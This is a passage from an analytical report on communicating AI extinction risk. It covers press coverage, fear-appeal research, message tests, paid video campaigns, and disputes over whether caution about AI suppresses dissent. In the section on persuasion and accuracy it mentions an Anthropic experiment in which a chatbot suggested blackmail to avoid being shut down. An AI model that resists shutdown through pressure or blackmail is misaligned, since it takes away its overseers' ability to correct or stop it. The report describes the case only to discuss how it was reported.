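written for clicks: 0.25 × 82 + 0.75 × 51.5 ≈ 59%.

The overall loss is small because the extra clicks offset part of it. About 34% of readers would have to click to offset all of it. Readers who stop at the summary lose out, and they were at least three-quarters of the total. When people had to answer from memory, they did worse whichever summary they had read, and the gap shrank to two or three points.

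None of the summaries was about AI, and the writers were not journalists, who answer to editors and have reputations to protect. Still, their headlines resembled those that news sites, blogs and Twitter users had given the same research. AI coverage probably misleads more by omission than by error, as the invented headline about Hugging Face does. The details left out would most likely be the counterparts of a study's sample and methods, such as the conditions of a safety test or the deadline attached to a probability.

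The extra clicks may be less useful for stories about AI, though. In Serra-Garcia's study, readers who wanted to know more received one or two pages about the research itself, while someone who clicks on a story about extinction may get only another opinion.

### Where does the 10% come from?

Prospect complains that reporters showed "remarkably" little interest in where Jacob Coxon's and Evan Hubinger's claims came from, and assumed that people who build AI must know best. Its main example is a BBC *Newsnight* interview on 9 September 2026. Geoffrey Hinton said that Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% was "not unreasonable", and the presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, replied, "Wow. Oh my god." Her reaction was natural, but viewers would have learned more if she had asked how anyone arrives at such an estimate.

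The criticism of that interview is fair, but one interview cannot show how the press behaved in general. The Los Angeles Times asked in a headline whether there was really a 10% chance that AI could kill us all. Supporting the broader claim would require counting how many stories in a large sample explained where the figure came from.

A good answer would begin by admitting that the figure is a judgement. A weather forecaster can check how often it rained on the days when she gave a 10% chance of rain, but nobody has a record of past AI extinctions to check against. What a researcher can do is break the estimate into steps. Imagine one who gives a 50% chance that someone builds superintelligence within ten years, a 50% chance that it then has dangerous goals, and a 40% chance that people fail to stop it:

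0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 10%.

The result is 29% if she raises the probability of each step by 20 points, and about 2% if she lowers each by 20 points. A single figure doesn't show this range. If a reporter asks for the steps, a viewer who finds 10% absurd can also say which step is too high.

Asking questions like these would not necessarily make Hubinger's figure less frightening. A reporter who looked into it would have found that the median answer in AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers was 5% in 2023 and 10% in 2024, though the survey question had no deadline.

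It also matters whether insiders base their estimates on evidence that outsiders cannot see. Cal Newport thinks they mostly don't. Singal quotes his argument that people from rationalist circles have always talked about AI this way, so their tone doesn't show that they have seen something new. Hinton's answer on *Newsnight* fits that view, because he left Google in 2023 and still found Hubinger's figure reasonable. If Newport is right, insiders' estimates deserve no extra weight, but outsiders can examine the reasons behind them. His argument is weaker for the pace of progress, where METR had to rely on internal data that Anthropic would not publish.

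Emily Bender argues more broadly in Prospect that the media need "many different kinds of expertise". That would help with questions about how companies and governments will behave, which engineers have no special ability to predict. Whether people would stop a dangerous system, as in the example above, is partly such a question.

### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

A speaker might leave out the range because she fears that people will stop trusting her. Experiments on other subjects suggest that the loss of trust would be small. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website, on topics such as immigration and global warming. People noticed when a figure came with a statement of uncertainty, but they trusted the figure and its source only slightly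 less. Most of that loss came from uncertainty expressed in words, and a numerical range had little effect on trust.

*A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) found that disagreement among experts tended to have negative effects on audiences, while technical uncertainty, such as a margin of error, had positive effects or none. An honest account of AI risk has to include both kinds of uncertainty. A speaker should do herself little harm by saying "I think about 10%, and it could be 2% or 30%," but she may do herself more by saying "Some of my colleagues say under 1% and others say over 90%."

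The results may not carry over fully, because many of the figures in such experiments are measured quantities, such as the number of migrants, and nobody can measure the chance of extinction. People who hear a range from 2% to 30% may correctly conclude that the speaker is making an educated guess.

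## How do communicators respond, and which messages work in tests?

People who warn about AI disagree about how to do it. Some state the risk of extinction as bluntly as they can. Others begin with jobs and children, describe real incidents, pay popular video makers to spread the message, or use a calmer tone. In tests, audiences respond best to harms they can picture and to events that have already happened. However, no published test appears to have measured which approach gets people to act.

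### A threat needs a remedy

A *fear appeal* is a message that tries to persuade people by describing a threat to them. Most research on fear appeals concerns health, and much of it uses the Extended Parallel Process Model. According to this theory, listeners judge both the threat (how bad it is and how likely it is to affect them) and the remedy (whether the recommended action works and whether they can take it).

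Listeners who believe in both the threat and the remedy will try to reduce the danger, while those who believe only in the threat will try to reduce their fear, *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* explains. They may, for example, avoid the subject, play it down or reject the message. Janis and Feshbach described similar reactions to frightening subjects in 1953, according to *Appeal to fear in health care*: people's attention wandered, they became hostile to the speaker, or they forgot or belittled the threat.

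If this theory is right, a bare warning of extinction from AI should mostly drive people away, because the threat is extreme and they have good reason to doubt the remedy. Unlike a smoker, who can quit, a person worried about superintelligence cannot make it safe alone. She can sign a petition or write to a politician, but that helps only if many others do the same, the government acts and rival countries comply.

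### Do frightening messages backfire?

The evidence only partly supports the theory. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples, totalling 27,372 people, to compare people who saw a fear appeal with people who saw a less frightening message or none. On average, fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour 0.29 standard deviations in the recommended direction. With one person picked at random from each group, the one who saw the fear appeal would be closer to the recommendation about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if fear appeals had no effect.

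| Type of fear appeal | Average effect | 95% confidence interval | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assured people that the remedy works or that they can carry it out | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 | 92 |
| Gave no such assurance | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 | 154 |
| Recommended a single action | 0.43 | 0.30 to 0.56 | 82 |
| Recommended a repeated action | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.29 | 166 |
| Mentioned death (effect on the same day) | 0.16 | 0.04 to 0.27 | 70 |
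| Did not mention death (effect on the same day) | 0.34 | 0.25 to 0.44 | 124 |

Fear appeals had twice the effect when they assured people about the remedy, as the theory predicts. But they still worked without that assurance, and Tannenbaum and colleagues identified no circumstances in which they backfire. A warning about AI that offers no remedy is therefore more likely to be weak than harmful. The figures for single actions are also encouraging for campaigners, since signing a petition takes only one decision, unlike giving up cigarettes.

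Results varied a good deal around these averages. In a 1966 experiment, for example, smokers who saw a fear appeal did far less of what it recommended than those in the comparison group. The table also compares different experiments, so messages that gave assurance may have been better in other ways too. About four in five samples concerned health. People in an experiment usually have to read what the researchers give them, but someone at home can close the page if they find a warning unbearable.

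Making a message more frightening seems to stop helping at some point. In the 21 samples that allowed a fair comparison, very frightening messages did no better than moderately frightening ones. The difference was −0.05, with a confidence interval from −0.34 to 0.24, so the data are too limited to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

Researchers still argue about fear appeals. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* notes that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours them, while the Drug Free Action Alliance thinks they don't work. One reason for the dispute is that attitudes are easier to change than behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found generally favourable effects on attitudes and intentions. Only one study measured behaviour, and its fear appeal made no difference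 to how many people got a tetanus vaccine.

### Doom and gloom about the climate

Climate change is a closer comparison to AI risk than smoking is, because no individual can stop either one. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 ways of encouraging climate action on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One of them was a "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change. A control group read a passage from a literary text.

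The gloomy message increased people's willingness to share climate information on social media by 12.1%, more than any other approach, and it worked even on people who mostly did not believe in climate change. Participants could also plant up to eight real trees by doing a tedious task with numbers, and the gloomy message appeared to reduce the number they planted. Support for climate policy fell among people whose belief in climate change was low to moderate, though average support did not fall.

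If people react to AI in the same way, frightening videos will spread widely but make some doubters more opposed to regulation. A campaigner who judges her work by views and shares would think it was going well, because those counts don't measure the added opposition.

The result for trees is weaker than it looks. The approaches that reduced planting also took participants the longest, so some people may have lost patience before the task began. About half of all participants planted the maximum, so no message could have raised the number much. *Psychological interventions that decrease psychological distance or challenge system justification increase motivation* even found some evidence that gloomy framing makes people more willing to exert effort for the climate.

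Vlasceanu and colleagues also describe a linked experiment in which academics and members of the public tried to predict the results. The academics predicted the effects on beliefs and policy support better than the public did. Neither group predicted the effects on behaviour accurately, even compared with simple rules such as assuming that nothing would work. This is a reason for AI campaigners to be less confident that their own approach will move people to act.

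### State the danger plainly

In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Nate Soares argues against softening the message. He writes that listeners pick up social cues, so they treat a belief as shameful if the speaker seems ashamed of it. He describes a dinner at which he urged other guests to speak their minds to an elected official. The boldest guest suggested that AI might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence might wipe out humanity and that this could start in as little as three years.

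Soares's main evidence is the advance praise for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He and Eliezer Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals, and five praised the book strongly. He acknowledges that few of the celebrities they emailed without an introduction replied, and that most elected officials and people who work in AI declined to comment. People who agree to read a book about extinction and lend their names to it are not a typical audience, and their praise cannot show that a gentler book would have done worse.

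Soares also discusses SB 1047, a California bill that, as he describes it, more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. The legislature weakened the bill and passed it, but the governor vetoed it. A friend who had helped write the bill concluded that it was slightly too controversial and that a milder version might have survived. Soares concluded that it was too mild to make sense, because people who expected everyone to die would not ask for annual reports. He thinks this mismatch makes listeners suspect a hidden motive, and he points out that politicians such as JD Vance discussed AI regulation as a way to protect established companies. Soares admits that the veto fits both theories equally well.

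His point about the mismatch is the best part of his case, and research on fear appeals gives it some support. A reporting requirement is a poor remedy for extinction, so a listener who hears it proposed alongside a warning of extinction has reason to doubt either the remedy or the threat. But proposing a remedy on the right scale, such as an international ban, does not solve the problem if listeners think governments would never agree to it, as many will.

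Soares suggests asking anyone who dismisses the danger what they know that Nobel laureates and the most cited researchers don't. This is a fair reply to someone who calls the worry fringe, but it does not support Soares's own near-certainty. Geoffrey Hinton, the most often quoted laureate, puts the risk at 10–20%, so the appeal to authority works best for a more moderate claim than the title of the book by MIRI's leaders, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

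By cowardice he means leaving things out, so his advice is not a defence of alarming language, though it is easily mistaken for one. He says a speaker who seems arrogant or overconfident can annoy people and cause a backlash. Speakers can follow his advice by mentioning extinction calmly, but not by shouting about deepfakes and leaving extinction out.

### Start with jobs and children

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that campaigners should start with harms that people already fear. They share the worry about extinction but think it cannot win over most people, because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and pay little attention to dangers unlike anything in their own lives.

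Trippenbach and colleagues admit that nobody has tested these psychological claims on AI. The claim about death has mixed support from other subjects. The table above shows that fear appeals that mentioned death had about half the immediate effect of those that didn't. Tannenbaum and colleagues did not count this as a difference, because the confidence intervals overlap. They barely do, though, and a direct comparison gives

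(0.34 − 0.16) / √(0.059² + 0.048²) ≈ 2.4 standard errors,

which researchers would usually call significant. So mentioning death may well weaken a message at first. But the experiments differed in other ways, the effect was still positive, and there was no clear sign of the same gap after more than two weeks. This evidence does not suggest that people reject a message because it mentions death.

Trippenbach's team also ran a message test. On 20 and 21 October 2025, 1,063 Americans compared 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and chose the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs scored highest, closely followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk scored lowest.

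In the paper's results, existential risk came last or second to last in most groups, but fourth out of six themes among people aged 18 to 24. The abstract overstates this result by describing existential risk as the weakest theme "across all demographics".

This kind of test also measures only which message people prefer. Participants read short statements and judged how compelling they were, and nobody checked what they did afterwards. Suppose a message about jobs raised the share of people who sign a petition from 10% to 20%, and one about extinction raised it from 10% to 18%. The extinction message could rank last even though it nearly doubled the signatures. One message would also rank first even if none of them led anyone to sign.

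With only three messages per theme, one bad sentence can also greatly lower a theme's score. A line about an AI that was a good therapist until it made the speaker doubt what was real lowered the mental health score a lot. Without that line, the score would have been average. Different messages about extinction might have scored better too.

The researchers work for organisations that want to influence policy or campaigns, so they have a stake in the answer. Trippenbach and Scala are from the Seismic Foundation, a group that The Philadelphia Inquirer describes as marketing veterans focused on AI safety. Their co-authors are from Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. But the result is not obviously convenient for people who worry about extinction, since it suggests that the public finds their main concern unpersuasive.

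Popular themes do not automatically lead to political action. In the Seismic team's focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely thought of politics as the solution. They often felt it was up to them to retrain, which was not the remedy campaigners wanted.

The strategy also depends on rules about everyday harms leading to rules about catastrophe. For example, anger about suicides linked to chatbots could lead to safety tests before release, outside audits and protection for whistleblowers, which would also help against larger dangers. Trippenbach and colleagues admit that politicians might instead stop at age limits for chatbots. The campaign would then have used up public concern on measures that do nothing about loss of control.

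Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign that mentioning extinction reduces concern about immediate risks, so campaigners who lead with present harms need not worry much that also mentioning it will weaken their message.

### Point to something that has happened

The research firm Engagious tested a message that combined several of these approaches. It held focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who turned dials to show their reactions as they listened. The first round took place on 28 and 29 July 2026, and the second on 13 and 20 August.

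In the first round, listeners heard that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. This is consistent with listeners discounting warnings from people who might profit from them, though the dial readings cannot confirm that this was the reason.

Between the rounds, the full extent of the attack on Hugging Face became public. Engagious replaced the three executives with a simple account of the attack. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Catastrophic risks that had sounded like fear-mongering in July now seemed plausible to them.

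Engagious recommends a four-part story that starts with current problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, followed by the Hugging Face incident, possible catastrophes and specific rules. The rules include government tests of AI systems, compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch" for a crisis. The order resembles Seismic's advice, except that Engagious includes catastrophe. The story also gives the audience a remedy, an approach that research on fear appeals supports.

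The whole improvement can't be credited to the incident, because Engagious also changed other parts of the script. It dropped the claim that AI makes people dumber, which had failed because users didn't think it applied to them, and replaced it with the more successful claim that AI is "dehumanizing". The new script also admitted that the risks sound like science fiction. Participants responded by mentioning films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator*, so the admission may have helped them picture the danger, made them less sceptical, or both. Removing the executives might have helped even if nothing had replaced them.

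To separate these explanations, researchers would have to randomly assign people to scripts that differ in only one respect. Engagious did not publish the number of participants either, and focus groups are too small to represent the country. They are good at revealing objections that a survey might miss. Some liberals doubted that the government could enforce the rules, and one woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" Conservatives disliked "more regulation" as an idea but accepted specific measures. Some conservative men feared that China would not restrain itself, and most of them supported a binding international agreement.

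In the first round, participants supported the six proposed measures whether or not they worried about future catastrophe, a finding that may matter more for policy than any change in the script. Campaigners who only want a law requiring safety tests may not need to convince anyone that AI could cause extinction, but they would need to do so for a policy that makes little sense without that risk, such as a ban on superintelligence.

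### Pay people who already have an audience

Some organisations have focused on who delivers the message. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes the Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme in Berkeley for about a dozen experienced video makers. During the programme, 60% of their videos had to be about AI's effects on society, such as automation or catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute planned to spend $100,000 a month on a similar scheme, which has funded 30 projects.

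ControlAI, a British nonprofit, reached a far larger audience by sponsoring a popular creator than through its own YouTube channel. Its own videos got a total of just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while an episode it sponsored of the popular science channel SciShow got 1.8 million. Creators also reach people whom researchers don't. Janet Oganah, one of the Berkeley fellows, has an audience that is about 70% female and includes many people in East Africa and the African diaspora. She mostly discusses AI in connection with work.

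View counts do not show whether these videos changed anyone's mind, however, and nobody appears to have tested their effect on viewers' beliefs. Even the presenters may not be convinced. Hank Green, who made the paid SciShow episode, told the newspaper that he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us", though he takes other views seriously.

Paid videos also make it easier to believe critics who say that a funded movement is behind the warnings about AI. David Sacks already blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI. Creators can limit the damage by disclosing who paid them and keeping control of what they say. Merve Hickok of the Center for AI & Digital Policy, a nonprofit that promotes fairness and accountability in AI, objects to the money on both sides. She told The Philadelphia Inquirer that it has polarised the field at a time when AI's effects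 on civil rights need more attention.

### Lower the tone

The most restrained response is to keep the warning but make it less dramatic, for example by giving a probability with an uncertainty range and leaving out mentions of dead children. Some people recommend this because they fear apocalyptic language encourages violence, and others because they think a calmer warning is more honest.

If very frightening messages really do no better than moderately frightening ones, a calmer tone probably loses little persuasive power. Giving numbers for uncertainty also seems to reduce trust only slightly. But calm messages get less attention. Gloomy messages spread best in the climate experiment, and an editor has less reason to run a story about a researcher whose estimate is 10% with a wide margin. This is a smaller problem for a cautious expert who already has an audience, such as a witness before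 a parliamentary committee, than for one nobody has heard of.

### Does September 2026 change the advice?

Both message tests took place before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Trippenbach and colleagues argued that three years of prominent warnings had not produced mass mobilisation, and that much of the population might be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with existential risk. That suggestion is hard to defend now that polls have found that most Americans are following the calls for a slowdown and are concerned about a threat to human survival.

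The narrower advice to lead with jobs and children may still be right. People can listen to a warning about extinction and still find a message about their children more compelling. Polls that repeated earlier questions found little change in general attitudes to AI, and support for caution was high before Coxon spoke. Nobody has shown that the September warnings led more people to contact a politician or join a campaign.

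Campaigners also can't easily reproduce what happened in September, when a researcher resigned, a chief executive agreed with him and a president called it all a hoax. The Hugging Face incident had also made the danger easier to picture, as it did for the Engagious groups. The events of September are therefore better evidence for pointing to incidents than for repeating the extinction claim more forcefully.

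The reaction in Britain suggests that people still lack an effective remedy. Those who told Opinium that they had cut down on AI found something they could do, but avoiding a chatbot does almost nothing to prevent extinction.

The Seismic team could cheaply check whether its ranking has changed by showing the same 18 messages to a new sample. Researchers could learn what moves people to act by copying the climate experiment in *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, which randomly assigned 7,624 American adults to one of 17 approaches or to a control group. Several approaches tried to convince people that their actions would make a difference. A version for AI could count how many people in each group write to a politician in the following month.

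### Where persuasion and accuracy conflict

A message can pass all of these tests and still mislead people. Drew Spartz, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, had little success with one about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. He changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video then got 10 million views. The detail was real, but many people who saw only the title will not have known that the experiment was a simulation and nobody was in danger.

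The table lists some other conflicts. The wordings are invented.

| Message | Why it may persuade | What an accurate speaker would add |
|---|---|---|
| "AI agents have already broken into a company." | It is a real event | One break-in does not establish how likely extinction is |
| "AI is coming for your job." | Many people already worry about this | Forecasts about jobs are uncertain too |
| "Sign here to stop AI from killing your family." | It offers an easy remedy | One signature changes very little, and the policy might fail |
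| "AI will kill us all." | It is short and shocking | The speaker's probability, unless she is nearly certain |

The conflict over remedies is the hardest to avoid, because people respond better when a speaker assures them that something will work, and nobody knows what will work against a superintelligence. ControlAI sponsored a video called "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You". The title combines a threat with a quick, easy action, largely in line with research on fear appeals. It also greatly exaggerates, since nothing that one person does in 17 seconds could noticeably change her chance of dying. A less exciting but more honest message could still give listeners something to do, by explaining that laws sometimes change when enough people write to their representatives and that writing takes a few minutes.

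Plain speaking can also be inaccurate. Soares tells people to say what they believe, and "everyone dies" accurately summarises what he believes. A researcher who puts the risk at 10% would be exaggerating if she borrowed his words, but she would be following his advice if she said "10%" without apologising for it. Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research likes to tell strangers in bars and airports, "I think we might all die." It starts conversations, he says, but "might" leaves the stranger to guess the probability.

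Leading with jobs or children can mislead people about the speaker's main concern. If she cares mostly about extinction and never mentions it, her listeners may feel cheated when they find out, and they will have learned nothing about that danger. Starting with jobs is honest if she is also concerned about them and goes on to explain her larger fear. The successful Engagious script followed that order and won over conservatives as well as liberals.

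## Does caution about AI suppress dissent?

Critics of the AI safety movement say it silences people who disagree with it, while people who warn about AI say companies silence them. The evidence against the companies is stronger. The clearest case is OpenAI, which until 2024 made some departing employees choose between keeping their shares and being free to criticise the company. Complaints about the safety movement mostly describe criticism, a lack of attention, or fear of punishment that may not have happened.

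### What counts as suppression

To judge whether dissent has been suppressed, it helps to ask who held the view, who had the power to punish them for it, what penalty that person or organisation imposed or threatened, and whether the speaker or anyone watching then said less. People often say they have been silenced when they have lost an argument or an editor hasn't replied to them.

Imagine a researcher who publishes an unpopular paper about AI. It doesn't matter whether the paper is alarming or reassuring.

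| What happens next | Is it suppression? |
|---|---|
| Another researcher finds a mistake, and most readers side with him | No, she has lost an argument |
| News programmes invite someone else | No, she has got less coverage |
| Strangers mock her online | Not by itself, though it may make her quieter |
| A funder rejects her next application because the paper was careless | No, if that is the real reason |
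| A funder tells her to withdraw the paper or lose her grant, and she withdraws it | Yes |

Outsiders will struggle to tell an honest rejection from a punishment, because a funder who wants to punish a critic can always say her work was careless.

A threat can also work so well that nobody has to carry it out. If 100 employees promise not to criticise their company and all of them keep the promise, there are no penalties to count, even though the company has suppressed all their criticism. Newspapers mostly report cases in which someone spoke anyway.

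A claim of suppression is *documented* if there is solid evidence on all four questions and *partly supported* if there is evidence on only some of them. It is *unsupported* if nobody has identified a penalty or a credible threat of one.

### Do sceptics get a hearing?

The linguist Emily Bender, who thinks talk of all-powerful AI flatters the companies that sell it, has criticised "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". Prospect, which quotes her, agrees that journalists listen to people from the industry with "wide-eyed credulity" and either ignore critics or put them in the "sceptics box".

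The complaint may well be fair, but it is about coverage rather than suppression. Bender's quoted remarks mention no threat to her job or funding, and Prospect gave her side of the argument a long article. Jack Stilgoe, an expert on science policy at University College London, doesn't describe suppression either. He writes in Prospect that rules built around "a future fantasy" lose sight of who holds power now, which is an objection to priorities that other people are free to hold.

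People who dismiss the risk of extinction have had excellent access to government. President Trump called the danger a hoax, and David Sacks, who says much the same, was his AI czar. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson said on 13 September that Congress could not rush AI legislation. The House then had one working week left before its break until after the midterm elections.

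None of this helps Bender much, because an administration can agree with her that the risk of extinction is a fantasy and ignore everything else she says. Sacks is also a sceptic, but he thinks new rules would entrench the biggest AI companies, whereas she thinks those companies already have too much power and wants more people to challenge it.

However, critics of AI's present harms have also had some success. In December 2024 a bipartisan House task force published a report that recognised the dangers of biased AI. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, welcomed the report as an important step, particularly on police use of facial recognition.

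Timnit Gebru, one of Bender's allies, left Google in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models, which she had written with Bender and others. Gebru says that Google fired her, while Google said that it had accepted her resignation. This looks much more like suppression than anything in the news coverage of September 2026. But any suppression came from a company developing the technology that the paper criticised, not from people who fear extinction.

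The claim that caution about AI shuts sceptics out of the debate is therefore unsupported. They may get less attention than they deserve, and someone could check this by counting the guests on news programmes and recording who employs them.

### The quarrel over "Democratising Risk"

A more serious charge is that the safety community punishes critics in its own ranks. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021), who both study existential risk, argued that their field's methods were "not yet fit for purpose" and might even increase the danger. They mainly criticised what they called the techno-utopian approach, which they considered by far the most influential in the field. They objected that it builds particular moral values into a seemingly neutral analysis of risk.

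Carla Zoe Cremer described the reaction in a forum post titled *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* (EA stands for effective altruism). She wrote that the paper had gone through 28 versions and more than 20 reviewers, and that she and Luke Kemp had lost "sleep, time, friends, collaborators, and mentors" over it. Some people, many of them senior scholars, had tried to prevent its publication, largely for fear of offending the movement's funders. Others had thanked them privately but did not want their names connected with the criticism.

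The funders replied in the same discussion. William MacAskill, a founder of the movement, offered to pay for more criticism of its ideas. One grantmaker promised not to hold the paper against its authors or their institutions in his decisions. Another wrote that whoever had predicted the funders' anger "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy", the movement's largest donor. The head of a smaller fund also wanted to finance critiques.

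It is clear who held the view and who could have punished them for it, but the evidence of a penalty is weak. Cremer herself wrote that she and Kemp did not know whether the fears about funding were justified. They lost friends and mentors, but people may end a friendship over a paper without trying to suppress it. Both were also still criticising the movement more than a year later, in an interview for the podcast Critiques of EA (2023).

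Other people may have kept quiet out of fear, even if the funders would never have acted. MacAskill's promise would do little to reassure a junior researcher who doubts that it will outlast the publicity. An anonymous commenter in the same discussion wrote that open disagreement "would probably destroy any prospects of getting hired or funded by EA orgs". The commenter was guessing about what employers would do, but the remark is good evidence of why they commented anonymously.

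Some readers thought the paper deserved its harsh reception. The most detailed critic said it was poorly argued, tried to cover too much, and skipped the case for *differential technological development*, the policy of slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones. Cremer replied that the paper was meant to list open questions, and that nobody holds the field's more orthodox papers to such a standard. This is an ordinary academic disagreement, and Cremer and Kemp could lose it without having been suppressed.

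But the same critic went further and wrote that if wrong arguments would do harm, funders had a responsibility to "reduce their reach". Several others objected, and one said that if such views were common in the community, he would take Cremer's complaint more seriously. He was right to worry, because people who think everyone's life is at stake can easily persuade themselves that a mistaken paper is dangerous, and funders can rarely be sure that they dislike a paper for its poor quality rather than its conclusion.

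Cremer's proposal to break up the big funders would reduce this problem. Say there is a 20% chance that any given funder holds a grudge against a critic. If there is only one funder, the critic has a 20% chance of losing all support. With three funders who decide independently, the chance that all three hold a grudge is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%.

The benefit shrinks if the funders ask each other for advice, which people in a small movement tend to do.

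The evidence partly supports the charge. There is first-hand testimony that people were afraid and that some withheld their names, but no evidence that a funder punished anyone. The episode concerned research on existential risk in general and took place before the public argument about AI doom, so it cannot show how people who fear AI treat outside sceptics.

### Are safety rules a form of censorship?

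The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the best-known version of this charge in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He argued that people who want to restrict what AI systems can say are repeating what happened to social media, where rules against the worst material grew into demands for ever more censorship. He thought the stakes were higher with AI because people will use it for almost everything. He was arguing by analogy, with the history of social media as his evidence.

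In December 2024, the Republican-led House Judiciary Committee accused the Biden administration of trying to control AI to suppress speech. Its report objected to official pressure on developers to reduce bias and misinformation, and to public grants for research on tools that detect misinformation. A Senate Commerce Committee document similarly claims that CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, became "an unaccountable censorship agency" and tells lawmakers to remember this before they create new agencies for AI.

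These critics have a point about what chatbots say. If officials could punish a developer whose chatbot gave unwelcome answers about vaccines or elections, millions of users would see fewer opinions, even without a ban. But research grants don't penalize anyone, and an agency's advice does so only if the agency can hurt a company that ignores it. So the claim that government pressure censored AI is partly supported at best.

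It also has little to do with the danger cautious experts warn about. A rule against biased answers controls what a system may output, and a rule that requires tests for hacking ability controls what a company may release. To suppress dissent, a movement would have to restrict what people may say *about* AI, and neither rule does that.

The bills before Congress in September 2026, as WLRN describes them, mostly deal with what companies build:

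| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Require audits of AI developers and let the commerce secretary suspend development that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk" |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Require developers of advanced AI to be able to shut their systems down |
| Sanders–Casar proposal | Ban companies from developing or deploying superintelligence |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Have a federal standards agency develop ways to find and control AI agents |

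Andreessen could republish his essay under all four. Sanders and Casar would ban companies from building superintelligence, but executives could still call the ban foolish.

A commerce secretary who disliked a company's politics could abuse the FRONTIER Act by threatening to suspend the company's work, and the company might then keep its opinions to itself. Sceptics who distrust the Biden administration and safety advocates who distrust Trump have the same reason to want a narrow definition of "imminent catastrophic risk" and a quick appeal to a court. Rules against publishing a model openly would raise a harder question about free speech, because American courts have sometimes treated computer code as speech.

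The charge that rules about dangerous AI capabilities censor people is unsupported. The possibility that a law could be abused is a good reason to draft it carefully, but it isn't evidence of censorship.

### What OpenAI asked people to sign

Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster behind *AI 2027*, left OpenAI in 2024 with nearly $2 million in shares that he had already earned. He risked losing them by refusing to sign a lifelong *non-disparagement agreement*, a promise not to criticise the company (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, 2026). OpenAI backed down after journalists reported on the agreement's terms.

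Companies have good reasons to ask for confidentiality. If an engineer could take OpenAI's training methods to a competitor, OpenAI would have less reason to pay to develop them. A non-disparagement agreement goes much further than a confidentiality agreement, because it forbids criticism that reveals no secrets, such as "I think this company is reckless".

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". They also pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, while the risks that worried them did not yet involve breaking the law. Six of the 13 signed anonymously.

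This case meets every part of the test. OpenAI had the power to impose a penalty, the penalty was the loss of shares, and insiders said that such agreements kept them quiet. It is the best-documented claim of silencing on either side of the debate.

OpenAI's agreement protected the company from criticism of any kind, so it doesn't show that OpenAI was singling out people who fear AI. An employee who left because he thought the company was exaggerating the danger would have faced the same choice. People with fears about safety were among those with the most to say.

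OpenAI made it expensive for Kokotajlo to speak, which also made his warning more credible. The public lost the chance to hear from colleagues who had the same worries but couldn't afford to speak.

A later case is much less certain. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a risky product launch and raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the firing was unrelated to her objections and that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. The timing is suspicious, but people who raise objections sometimes also break rules, and an outsider cannot tell which explanation is true. Sayidali and colleagues argue that this uncertainty is itself a warning to everyone still at the company, since almost nobody in her position can prove retaliation.

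### Subpoenas to critics

OpenAI has also used the courts against some of its critics, though it gives an innocent reason. In August 2025 a sheriff's deputy interrupted Nathan Calvin's dinner to deliver a subpoena, a legal order to hand over documents. Calvin is the general counsel of Encode, a nonprofit that had campaigned for SB 53, a Californian AI safety law. Krietzberg (2025) reports in *OpenAI’s Legal Battlefield* that there were two subpoenas, one for Encode and one for Calvin himself.

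Encode was not the only nonprofit that OpenAI subpoenaed. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reported that at least seven had received subpoenas after criticising the company. They called the demands too broad and said that OpenAI was trying to intimidate them.

All the subpoenas came from OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk, who runs a competing AI company. In The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that Encode had taken Musk's side early on, that OpenAI wanted to find out whether competitors were behind its critics, and that it is normal for a sheriff to deliver subpoenas. He also denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53.

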